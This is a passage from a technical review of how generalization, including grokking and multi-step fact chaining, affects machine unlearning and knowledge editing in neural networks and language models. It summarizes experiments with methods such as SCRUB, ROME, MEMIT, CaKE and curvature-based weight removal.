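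No published study seems to have directly compared adding exceptions to a network before and after it groks modular addition. Researchers could train one network only on correct sums, then add the same exceptions to a memorizing copy and a grokked copy, using the same method and matched effective learning rates. The exceptions and the pairs used to measure locality would have to come from the training set, since the memorizing copy gets unseen pairs wrong even before the edit. Training could then continue with or without the exceptions. If generality makes exceptions harder to keep, the grokked copy should return to the true sums sooner, or its weights should have to change more to keep the exceptions.

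## Removing training examples before and after generalization

The most direct evidence that generalization makes a network easier to edit comes from experiments that remove the influence of training examples. Liang and Li applied the same removal methods to networks saved before and after grokking. The later copies usually forgot more of the chosen examples and were more accurate on everything else afterward. How much this counts against the hypothesis that generalization makes editing harder depends on what each copy had learned and on how a network should treat an example it has forgotten.

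### What a network should do after forgetting

Under the retraining standard, the ideal result is the network that training would have produced without the chosen examples. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, relate the difficulty of getting there to a memorization score. For an example *i* in a dataset *D*, the score compares how often repeated training runs get *i* right with and without it in the data:

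$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained on } D] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } i]$$

If a network memorizes sums modulo 113, the score for 57 + 80 is close to 1, because a network that never saw this pair would get it right only by luck. If the network groks, the score is close to 0, because a network retrained without this pair would still answer 24. Removing the pair then doesn't require changing the answer, although the weights may still hold traces of the pair.

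Zhao and colleagues tested methods for removing the influence of 3,000 training images at a time from image classifiers. Most methods came closer to matching a network retrained without those images when the classifier had memorized them less. Every method did worse when the classifier represented the removed and retained images similarly. Removal should therefore be easier after grokking if the network then relies less on memorized answers or represents the removed and retained examples more distinctly.

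In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue that the goal of removal depends on the application, and it isn't always to meet the retraining standard. A developer removing a bias wants the network never to repeat the unwanted labels. For privacy, the error on forgotten examples should be only as high as a retrained network's, because an unusually high error could help an attacker work out that an example was once in the training data (membership inference).

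### The image experiments

Liang and Li tested five removal methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forgotten examples, so their loss goes up.
- ∇τ combines gradient ascent on the forgotten examples with ordinary training on the retained ones.
- Fisher forgetting adds noise to weights that matter for the forgotten examples.
- Fine-tuning trains on the retained examples alone and relies on the network to forget the rest.
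- SCRUB trains a copy of the network to imitate the original on retained examples and depart from it on forgotten ones.

Kurmanji and colleagues developed SCRUB, which minimizes:

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} d(x) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} \ell(x) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{forgotten}} d(x)$$

Here *d* measures how far the copy's output probabilities are from the original's, *ℓ* is the ordinary training loss, and *N*<sub>r</sub> and *N*<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of retained and forgotten examples. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the objective pushes the copy to disagree with the original on forgotten examples. In practice, SCRUB alternates between training on the two groups, then trains further on the retained examples.

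The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Liang and Li picked two categories and removed 15% or 50% of their images (1,500 or 5,000 images in the standard training set). They kept the other images in those categories, so the network had to forget particular photographs rather than a whole category. They saved an early copy of the network before the delayed jump in accuracy and a grokked copy after it, at around step 500,000, and averaged the results over three runs.

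These are the results for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with 15% of the images removed. Each cell gives the accuracy of the early copy, then the grokked copy:

| Method | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 86.3% / 100% | 79.3% / 100% | 73.7% / 80.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.4% / 79.5% | 78.5% / 89.7% | 73.1% / 81.9% |
| ∇τ | 57.3% / 47.1% | 61.9% / 84.3% | 68.9% / 76.0% |
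| Gradient ascent | 75.6% / 70.9% | 75.2% / 81.0% | 69.7% / 80.4% |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.6% / 80.4% | 77.1% / 99.4% | 71.8% / 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.3% / 90.1% | 30.4% / 87.9% | 32.2% / 70.7% |

With every method, the grokked copy correctly classified fewer of the forgotten images and more of the others. Its results also varied less between runs. With gradient ascent, the standard deviation of accuracy on forgotten images was 15.9 points for the early copy and 1.3 for the grokked one. The fine-tuning row may be unreliable, because training the early copy on retained images unexpectedly cut its accuracy on those same images from 79% to 30%.

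The larger problem is that the early copy had not memorized its training data. A network on the plateau before grokking gets nearly all its training examples right, but the early copy got only about 79% of the retained images right. Its accuracy on test images was under 6 points lower. For the grokked copy the difference was 19 points, so by that measure it had memorized more than the early copy. The experiment therefore compares an undertrained network with a fully trained one that both generalizes and memorizes.

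SCRUB lowered accuracy on forgotten images by 20.5 points in the grokked copy and by 0.9 in the early one. But the early copy may have had few memorized answers to lose, in which case a good removal method should hardly have changed it. Measured from each copy's own starting point, the grokked copy also lost more accuracy on retained images with two of the methods. It lost 10 points with SCRUB, compared with less than 1 for the early copy, and 19 points with gradient ascent, compared with 4. The grokked copy lost less than the early copy with the other three methods.

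Some of the advantage disappeared when Liang and Li removed 50% of the images. After ∇τ, the early ResNet got 87.8% of the forgotten images right and the grokked one got 87.2%. The difference with gradient ascent was also small when they chose the forgotten images at random from all ten categories, at 63.0% against 61.4% in the 15% setting.

A smaller convolutional network (CNN) showed larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. After SCRUB at the 15% setting, the early CNN got 25.1% of the forgotten images right and the grokked one only 3.7%. However, test accuracy also fell from 52% to 23% in the early CNN and from 65% to 28% in the grokked one, so neither forgot selectively. The order reversed after ∇τ at the 50% setting, where the early CNN got 3.1% of the forgotten images right and the grokked one 6.0%, though both figures varied by several points between runs.

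The claim that grokked networks forget faster comes from the same CNN. When ∇τ was used to remove 15% of the images, the grokked copy needed 5 to 8 steps to forget them and the early copy needed 15 to 20. Test accuracy ended below 30% in both, so the grokked copy mostly reached a badly damaged state sooner. When 50% were removed, the two copies forgot at nearly the same speed.

### Why grokking might help

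Liang and Li think grokking separates the computations for different examples. To test this, they compared the gradients from forgotten and retained images, which are the directions of weight change that raise the loss on each group fastest. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, so a small step that raises the loss on forgotten images also raises it on retained ones. The similarity fell from 0.999 in the early ResNet to 0.426 in the grokked one, and from 0.990 to 0.521 in the CNN.

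They explain the drop with a simple model in which the network consists of modules and each image uses any given module with probability *p*. Two images both use a module with probability *p*², and *ρ* is the similarity of their gradients inside a module they share. The expected overlap between their gradients is therefore proportional to *p*²*ρ*. The squared length of each gradient is proportional to *p*, which gives:

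$$\text{similarity} = \frac{p^2\rho}{p} = p\rho$$

The estimate that each image uses about half the modules comes from a measured similarity of 0.45 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.9. But *ρ* is a guess, and if it were 0.5, each image would use 90% of the modules and the network would hardly be modular.

More complete training could also lower the similarity without changing how the network is organized. At an exact minimum of the training loss, with no weight decay, the total gradient is zero. The contributions from forgotten and retained images must then cancel, so they point in opposite directions. The grokked copies were much closer to fitting all their training images than the early ones, which might explain some of the drop.

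Two further comparisons do more to isolate the cause. One used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Liang and Li used gradient ascent to remove examples at the 15% setting on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. Afterward, accuracy on retained and test images was 25% to 29% for the early network, 41% to 47% for the SAM network and 48% for the grokked one. They conclude that flatness alone can't explain the benefit, since the grokked network also forgot more. But in this test, flatness evidently accounted for most of the gain in accuracy on retained and test images, and SAM achieved it without the long training that grokking requires.

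The other comparison used a network based on splines, which are functions made of simple pieces. It matched the grokked network's perfect training accuracy and had almost the same test accuracy, 92.7% against 92.8%. After gradient ascent, the spline network's test accuracy was 14.5% and it got 15.9% of the forgotten images right, compared with 48.3% and 6.4% for the grokked network. The spline network is a fairer match than the early copy, and the result supports the view that grokked networks have some internal property that helps with removal. It also shows that generalizing well isn't enough, because the spline network did that too.

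### Early and late learning in a language model

Liang and Li also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. The model as a whole did not grok, so they looked for individual examples that seemed to have grokked. They called an example "locally grokked" if its loss fell by less than 0.01 between the 20th and 100th passes through the data, and "ungrokked" if it fell by more than 0.5.

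All six methods tested removed the locally grokked examples more easily than the others. Before removal, the score for how readily someone could extract the targeted answers was 0.597 for both kinds of example. Gradient ascent on 50 questions lowered it to 0.344 for the locally grokked examples and 0.518 for the others. The model also usually kept more of its other answers when the locally grokked examples were removed.

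However, a low loss after 20 passes shows only that the model learned an example early. Most details about an invented author don't follow from any rule, so early memorization is at least as likely an explanation as generalization. Liang and Li argue that these examples were not simply easy, because their answers were slightly longer on average (157 characters against 150). But length is a weak measure of difficulty, and the test for local grokking includes no unseen questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about facts learned early and late than about general circuits.

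The way a model produces an answer may still affect how easily the model forgets that answer. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, traced the circuits behind TOFU answers before removing anything. They first found a few examples that were especially easy or hard to remove, then scored all the others by how closely their circuits resembled those of each group. Averaged over four methods, the forgetting score was 57.8 for the standard set of examples, 61.1 for a set predicted to be easy and 43.7 for a set predicted to be hard. Easy examples relied on shorter paths in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on longer paths that reached later layers. Since these are invented facts too, the result doesn't show whether answers produced by a general circuit would be easy or hard to remove.

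### Forgotten examples that stay correct

After SCRUB, the grokked ResNet still classified about 79% of the forgotten photographs correctly, close to its 82% on test photographs. This may be the result to expect from successful removal, since a network that has learned to recognize dogs will recognize most dogs even in photographs it has forgotten.

Liang and Li count lower accuracy on forgotten images as better, but this can mislead because their own retrained networks classified most of those images correctly without training on them. On SVHN, a network retrained without 15% of the examples in the chosen categories got 84% of the removed examples right. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the retrained network got 68% right, counting an answer as right if it was among the network's top five. Gradient ascent on SVHN reduced accuracy on forgotten images to 11.8% in the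 early copy and 6.4% in the grokked one. The grokked copy therefore scores better, although the early copy is slightly closer to the retrained network. The retrained network is an imperfect comparison because it got only 87% of its own training images right, while the grokked network had started at 100%.

Membership inference is a better test of whether an example has left a trace, because a model doesn't automatically score well by giving wrong answers. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. After SCRUB at the 50% setting, the attack was right 84% of the time on the early ResNet and 68% on the grokked one. After gradient ascent, it was right 58% and 56% of the time. These results also favor the grokked copy, but the attack still did better than chance on both.

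Generalization makes it harder to remove an output by deleting training examples. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of an image generator that is retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman but might still draw a recognizable Spiderman from other training data, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting those photographs as well might not be enough, and deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue would remove far more than intended. Similarly, if a model has learned from the records of many similar people, a user who supplies someone's age and address might still get a good guess about that person's health, even after the developer has deleted that person's own records.

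### Facts that follow from other facts

A language model can also give away a removed fact through other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call removal superficial if the target fact is gone but still follows from what the model retains. Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *U* the facts that a method removes, and *R* a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω contains all the retained facts and everything that the rules can derive from them. Deep unlearning of a fact *k* requires that:

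$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

Suppose a model knows three facts about an invented family:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

Under one rule in the dataset, if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is also hers. If a developer removes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, that rule still derives it from who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is. The developer must also remove either one of those facts. If the model has also learned that Camila is Wyatt's mother, the developer must remove that fact too, because another rule derives a woman's child from the child's mother.

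Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method removed. If there are several such sets, they use the one the method came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model retains. In the three-fact example, removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2, because each sufficient set has two members. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 0, because the one fact that could have stayed is gone.

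Their test data contain 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, plus 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, so the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts when a single fact was deeply removed. Removing only the target with the same method did very little damage to other facts. Deep removal of one fact could require deleting more than ten facts, and it damaged other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs.

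Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) applied this test to real facts from an encyclopedic database in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They removed 200 facts from each of two models, collected related facts that the models retained, and had a stronger language model judge whether the removed facts could be inferred from them. Counting such clues lowered the measured success of removal by at least 20% in most tests. For example, after one removal, a model no longer reliably reported that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, which it identified as the building's owner. These links support a guess more than a deduction, so this test is stricter than one based on logical rules. When a model retained at least 80% of the neighboring facts, it usually retained most of the clues too.

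A more selective approach deletes only enough related facts to stop a model from inferring the one that was removed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. After a model loses the fact that they are siblings, it can still infer it from their shared parents, Arthur and Molly. There is one route through each parent, and each route needs two facts, one linking Ron to that parent and one linking Ginny. Deleting Ginny's links to both parents blocks both routes, so Ron's links can stay. The method searches for such routes, then finds the set of facts that blocks all of them with the lowest total penalty. Deleting a fact carries a higher penalty if the model assigns it higher confidence.

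Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts in each of two recent models with around 30 billion weights. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B with gradient ascent, where 1 is the best possible score in every column:

| What they removed | Routes to the target broken | Neighboring facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Only the targets | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
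| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the cheapest sufficient set | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing every supporting fact blocked all the routes, but only because it wrecked the model. Removing the minimal set avoided that but left many routes open. On the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, this broke 93% of the routes by the same measure, but left only 75% of neighboring facts unchanged. As the number of targets grew from 50 to 200, the score for broken routes on Qwen, averaged over five methods, fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

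All three studies of deducible facts ask the model about supporting facts, then assess separately what follows from them. They therefore measure what a determined person could reconstruct, which may be more than the model would deduce on its own. Their results still show that an answer becomes harder to remove as more of the model's remaining knowledge implies it. Even removal that precisely targeted the lookup of one fact would leave other facts from which it could be deduced.

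A family relationship can be made impossible to deduce without deleting all the others, because it follows from only a few of them. In addition modulo 113, however, any sum can be derived from any other using the rule that raising either number by one raises the answer by one. Making 57 + 80 = 24 impossible to deduce would therefore mean deleting the entire table of 12,769 sums.

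## Adding facts to a model that reasons over them

When a model can derive one fact from others, facts become harder to remove, but a new fact should also become more useful. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should be able to infer that the tower is now in France. This section covers edits that replace or add single stored facts, and the general circuit is the one that combines facts. The main concern is therefore whether an edit spreads to the facts that follow from it.

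### Two-step questions and bridge entities

A model can answer "When was Barack's wife born?" in two steps, first finding that Barack's wife is Michelle, then that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the *bridge entity*, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. The model could instead memorize "Barack's wife was born in 1964" as a separate fact.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how a network moves from storing combinations of facts to chaining the facts themselves. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many two-step combinations of them. They kept 5% of the facts out of every combination, so those facts appeared in training only on their own.

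The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000, and until then it got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. It took around 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right, a delayed generalization known as grokking. But it generalized only to combinations of the 95% of facts that had not been reserved. On combinations of the reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, although the network could answer direct questions about those facts.

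Grokking came sooner when the training data contained more combinations per fact. Adding more entities without changing that ratio made no difference, so Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters more than a critical dataset size. They explain this by how much each circuit has to store. At 7.2 combinations per fact, a memorizing circuit stores about 274,000 combinations as well as the 40,000 facts. The general circuit stores each fact at most twice, for a maximum of 80,000 entries. Adding entities increases both totals in the same proportion.

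The same count suggests that the general circuit should be easier to edit, although this is a calculation, not an experimental result. Each unreserved fact appears in about 14 training combinations on average, half the time as the first step and half as the second. An editor would have to rewrite about 15 entries to change that fact everywhere in a memorizing circuit, but only two in the general circuit.

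### Why one fact may need two copies

Wang and colleagues traced the general circuit and found that it divides at layer 5. For an input such as "Barack, wife, born," the layers up to that point look up the bridge entity, Michelle. The later layers combine Michelle with "born" and look up 1964. The bridge entity could be detected at layer 5 throughout grokking. But swapping in the vector from a different input rarely changed the final answer at the start of grokking, and changed it much more often by the end. Grokking therefore seems mainly to have added the second lookup.

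Once the network has retrieved Michelle at layer 5, it can't reuse the early layers to retrieve her birth year, so the later layers need their own copy of that fact. They learn one only if the fact appears in training as the second step of some combination. The reserved facts never appeared that way, which explains why the network couldn't chain them.

Suppose an editor changes Michelle's birth year to 1970 in such a network. The answers depend on which copy the edit reaches:

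| Copy edited | "When was Michelle born?" | "When was Barack's wife born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1964 | 1964 |
| Early layers only | 1970 | 1964 |
| Later layers only | 1964 | 1970 |
| Both | 1970 | 1970 |

An edit to the early copy alone would pass an ordinary efficacy test, and probably a test with reworded questions. Only a two-step question would reveal that the model still uses the old birth year.

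Some general circuits need only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is older. It learned to look up both ages in the early layers and compare them in the later ones. After grokking, it could also compare reserved facts. An edit to someone's age should therefore carry over to every comparison involving that person, but Wang and colleagues did not test edits.

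Experiments on a language model fit the two-copy account. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths. They prompted the model to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. One example is the question of which country the world's tallest building is in. An edit to which building is tallest changes the first step, while an edit to where the Burj Khalifa stands changes the second. Locality in this table is the share of tests in which similar subjects kept their old answers:

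| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, first step edited | Two-step accuracy, second step edited | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Early edits worked better when the edited fact was the first step of the reasoning. Late edits worked better when it was the second, even though they were much worse at changing the direct answer. For second-step facts, the model answered a reworded direct question correctly 79.7% of the time after a layer 5 edit and 28.1% after a layer 20 edit. Writing the fact into six layers helped most with second-step edits, but it ruined locality and made the model's text repetitive. An editor can therefore supply the missing copy, but repeating ROME to do so does far too much damage.

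### New facts in a grokked network

If the early and later layers used the same weights, one copy of a fact might serve both steps. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the last four layers share the weights of the first four. The network could then learn to combine reserved facts, but much more slowly than it learned other combinations.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a network with shared weights receives new facts after grokking. The dataset again had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, with 5% reserved. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to find the right bridge entity for combinations of reserved facts, but it did not use the bridge reliably until about step 1,000,000.

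They then fine-tuned the network on 2,000 new facts about the existing entities. To prevent forgetting, they also included 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions that those facts could answer. They included no two-step questions about the new facts.

When the network learned a new first-step fact that led to a familiar entity, it could almost immediately combine that fact with those it had already learned about the entity. At the second step, the network found the right bridge entity but didn't retrieve the new fact about it. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network would need either another period of grokking or much more fine-tuning data that used the new facts in combinations.

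They also trained two other networks for comparison. One received full supervision, meaning its training data also paired each reserved fact from the test questions with an ordinary fact, in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, all its correct answers to combinations of reserved facts came through the bridge entity. It then handled new facts just as the grokked network did. A network could therefore reach this circuit without grokking when its training data included each fact in both positions.

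The researchers call the other network "fake grokked." Its extra combinations used reserved facts only at the second step. Its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but its middle layers didn't find the bridge entity before it answered. After fine-tuning, it memorized the new facts but failed to combine them with old ones. The network that chained facts through a bridge could use new facts in ways this one couldn't, which supports the view that a general circuit makes edits easier. The training data also differed, so the circuit may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that a late jump in accuracy is poor evidence of how well a network will use new facts.

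The second step failed even though shared weights should have made it easier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They found that in an ordinary transformer, reserved facts eventually worked at the first step but never at the second. For a direct question, the early layers have already retrieved the answer, so the later layers learn only to turn it into output and aren't trained to look up a fact from an internal vector for the bridge entity.

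Zhang and colleagues trained a network that ran the same four layers twice, and it answered 97% of combinations with a reserved fact at the second step. Its vector for the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the vector for that entity's name, compared with about zero in the ordinary network, so the second pass could look up a fact much as if the name were in the question. But if a network learns a fact only from the name, during brief fine-tuning, it may not yet be able to retrieve that fact from a vector that only resembles the name's.

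These results may not carry over to ordinary language models, which have separate weights in each layer. He, Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to networks whose layers share weights, and they expect standard transformers to have more trouble combining facts they learned separately.

### Two-step questions after an edit to a language model

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE, which tests edited language models on questions that need two to four facts, at least one of which an edit has changed. Cohen and colleagues followed with RippleEdits, which tests the wider consequences of an edit, or its *ripple effects*. On both, a model could state a new fact correctly and still fail to use it.

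*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. When asked for the capital of his country, the edited model should answer London, but a model edited with MEMIT answered Moscow and one edited with AlphaEdit answered Birmingham. Across MQuAKE, a Llama 3 8B model edited with ROME answered 86.8% of the individual steps correctly but only 17.6% of the full questions.

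The position of the edited fact mattered here too. ROME, which edits early layers, did better when the edited fact was the first step. WISE, a method that edits later layers, did better when it was the second. CaKE therefore trains a model to use each new fact at both depths. For a person who is now a citizen of Japan, another language model writes practice questions such as these:

- A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. On which page is this person's country? The model has to use the new fact first and then look up the page.
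- Three people wear red, blue and green, and this person wears green. Which country is the person in green from? The model has to identify the person first, so it needs the new fact later.

The pages and colors are arbitrary, so the practice questions don't reveal the test answers. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned small matrices added throughout the model. Llama 3 8B answered 57.3% of the full questions correctly with CaKE, compared with 27.6% after similar fine-tuning on the plain facts. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 65.4% and 53.2%. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

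However, an average over all such questions can hide whether the model reasons from the new fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separated questions whose final answer is the newly written entity from questions where that entity is only a bridge, an intermediate step toward the answer. Fine-tuning teaches a model to say the new entity, so the model can do well on the first kind without reasoning from the new fact. On 213 questions of the second kind, CaKE scored between 27% and 34% on three models, while fine-tuning on the plain facts scored 30% on each.

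A model can use an edited fact in multi-step reasoning only if it can chain facts at all, so judging an edit fairly also requires knowing how well the model chains unedited facts. With their original facts, the same models answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions. Other models do worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question, even with all the facts in the prompt.

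In Shi's tests, the reasoning was mostly intact, but the edit failed to supply it with the right input. One edit made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the fine-tuned model output "Latvia" and the CaKE model output "Russian" instead of "Latvian." Shi then replaced the internal vector for the bridge (the intermediate entity, here her country) with the original model's vector for the new entity, and accuracy on one model rose from at most 28% to about 55%.

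Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains for this directly. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya," and *e* is the original model's vector for "Latvia" in the neutral sentence "This is about Latvia." The penalty is zero when *h* and *e* are identical. Another term keeps the vectors for a few other people's countries from changing.

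After editing with LEGIBLE, the models answered 62% to 71% of the bridge questions, more than they did with their own facts, and LEGIBLE used no two-step practice questions. Locality was still weak, since only 46% to 66% of facts about other subjects with the same relation survived the edit. CaKE preserved even fewer, 25% to 39%. AlphaEdit preserved at least 93%, and models edited with it answered 46% to 53% of the bridge questions, but only 6% to 12% of questions in which the edit changed just the second step. That fits the two-copy account, because AlphaEdit writes to early layers and its edits respond to the subject's name, which isn't in the question when the subject is the bridge.

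### When the model writes out the steps

In all these tests, the model has to answer immediately, whereas chatbots often write out their reasoning. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited four chat models and asked them two-step questions as an ordinary user would, without telling them to reason step by step. Another language model graded how well the edited models reasoned from the new fact in each response, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100.

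The table shows average scores out of 100, with models ordered by Ye and colleagues' ranking of general capability. MEND uses a second network to convert training gradients into an edit.

| Method | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
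| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |

ROME and MEMIT, which did badly on MQuAKE, produced edits that the models could often use in reasoning. Ye and colleagues call this *compositional generalization*. The editing method only has to install the new fact, because the model can already combine facts. After MEMIT edited Qwen3.5 to place Wanne-Eickel Central, a German railway station, in Switzerland, the model listed German, French, Italian and Romansh as the official languages of the station's country.

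More capable models made modestly better use of ROME and MEMIT edits. With ROME, the smallest model scored almost 50 and the strongest scored 16 points more. With fine-tuning and MEND, scores did not rise steadily with capability. Four models from different families are too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences.

Written reasoning probably explains much of the contrast with MQuAKE. In 81% of its correct answers, the ROME-edited Qwen3.5 worked through the first step and then the second. Once the model has written that the station is in Switzerland, it can use that text to handle the next step like a direct question, without needing a second copy of the fact or a suitable internal vector for the bridge. Yao and colleagues similarly say that writing out the steps turns one hard question into several simple ones.

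Ye and colleagues' questions also differ from MQuAKE's in ways that could raise the scores. Each question includes the edited subject, so the new fact is always the first step, where ROME works best. The grader also gave partial credit. A stricter comparison would test the same edited models on the same questions with and without written steps, and would include edits to the second step, where writing down the bridge entity should help most.

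As on GPT-J, ROME also damaged other facts about the edited subject. In text-completion tests on Qwen3.5, the new answer was more probable than the right one in 67% of questions about such facts. Ye and colleagues point out that an edit doesn't determine how it should generalize. For instance, a training example naming Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder fits both "Microsoft's founder is Steve Jobs" and "whenever Microsoft comes up, say Steve Jobs." Reasoning from the new fact can help a model apply it where it's relevant, but can't prevent this kind of error.

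### How reasoning exposes an incomplete edit

Scores for individual answers tended toward extremes. With ROME on Qwen3.5, 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got zero. In one of the failures that Ye and colleagues show, a MEMIT-edited Qwen3.5 first stated the new fact, then withdrew it and answered from the old one. A test that scored only the first sentence would have counted that edit as a success.

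Reasoning can bring back an old answer when other facts still support it. Suppose an edit changes Michelle's birth year from 1964 to 1970, but the model also recalls that she finished university in 1985. If it writes out both facts, it may infer that she would have been 15 and return to 1964. A model that only recalled stored answers would keep outputting 1970. The related facts that let a model reconstruct a fact a developer has removed can therefore also undermine a replacement. To make the new year consistent, the developer would also have to change the graduation date, and perhaps other facts that depend on it.

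This complicates comparisons between models. A model that can't chain facts will fail a two-step question both before and after an edit, so the question can't be used to tell whether the edit was complete. If a model can chain facts, an edit can succeed in more ways, but testers can also find more failures. If researchers count only the failures, the better reasoner may look harder to edit even when the same method has changed the same stored fact equally well in both models. It is fairer to compare each model's use of new facts with its use of unedited ones, as Shi did.

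## How much of a language model's behavior is general computation

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers can often tell which weights compute the rule and which store answers. A language model uses the same set of weights to recite passages, recall facts, do sums and follow arguments, and it is not obvious which of these abilities depend on recall. Researchers can test this by deleting the parts of the weights that few inputs rely on and seeing which abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to a model with 7 billion weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their edit is much broader than deleting chosen facts or examples.

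### Why memorization looks flat on average

Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance *t* in some direction raises the loss by about *ht*²/2, where *h* is the curvature in that direction. The model depends heavily on directions where *h* is large, while the weights can move along directions where *h* is close to zero with little effect.

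Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved. The model depends on particular weights to reproduce that example, so a small change to them spoils it. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses in an average over many examples, because each memorized example depends on different directions. Here is an invented case with 1,000 examples:

| What the direction does | Curvature where it matters | Examples where it matters | Average curvature |
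|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one passage | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Helps with grammar everywhere | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |

The first direction has 50 times the curvature of the second for the stored passage, but only one-twentieth as much on average. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove many memorized passages at once, even if nobody knows which passages were memorized.

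### Deleting the flat directions

A matrix with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives, too many to calculate for a large model. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) is a shortcut. For one matrix *W*, let *a* be the vector that enters it and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. Adding a small multiple of *uvᵀ* to *W* changes the loss on one example in proportion to (*u* · *g*)(*v* · *a*). The average square of this quantity estimates the curvature in that direction, and K-FAC simplifies it by treating the two factors as independent:

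$$E\left[(u\cdot g)^2 (v\cdot a)^2\right] \approx E\left[(u\cdot g)^2\right]\,E\left[(v\cdot a)^2\right]$$

The method needs only two matrices of averages, *A* = *E*[*aaᵀ*] for the inputs and *G* = *E*[*ggᵀ*] for the gradients. The edit then has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model to estimate *A* and *G*. The gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
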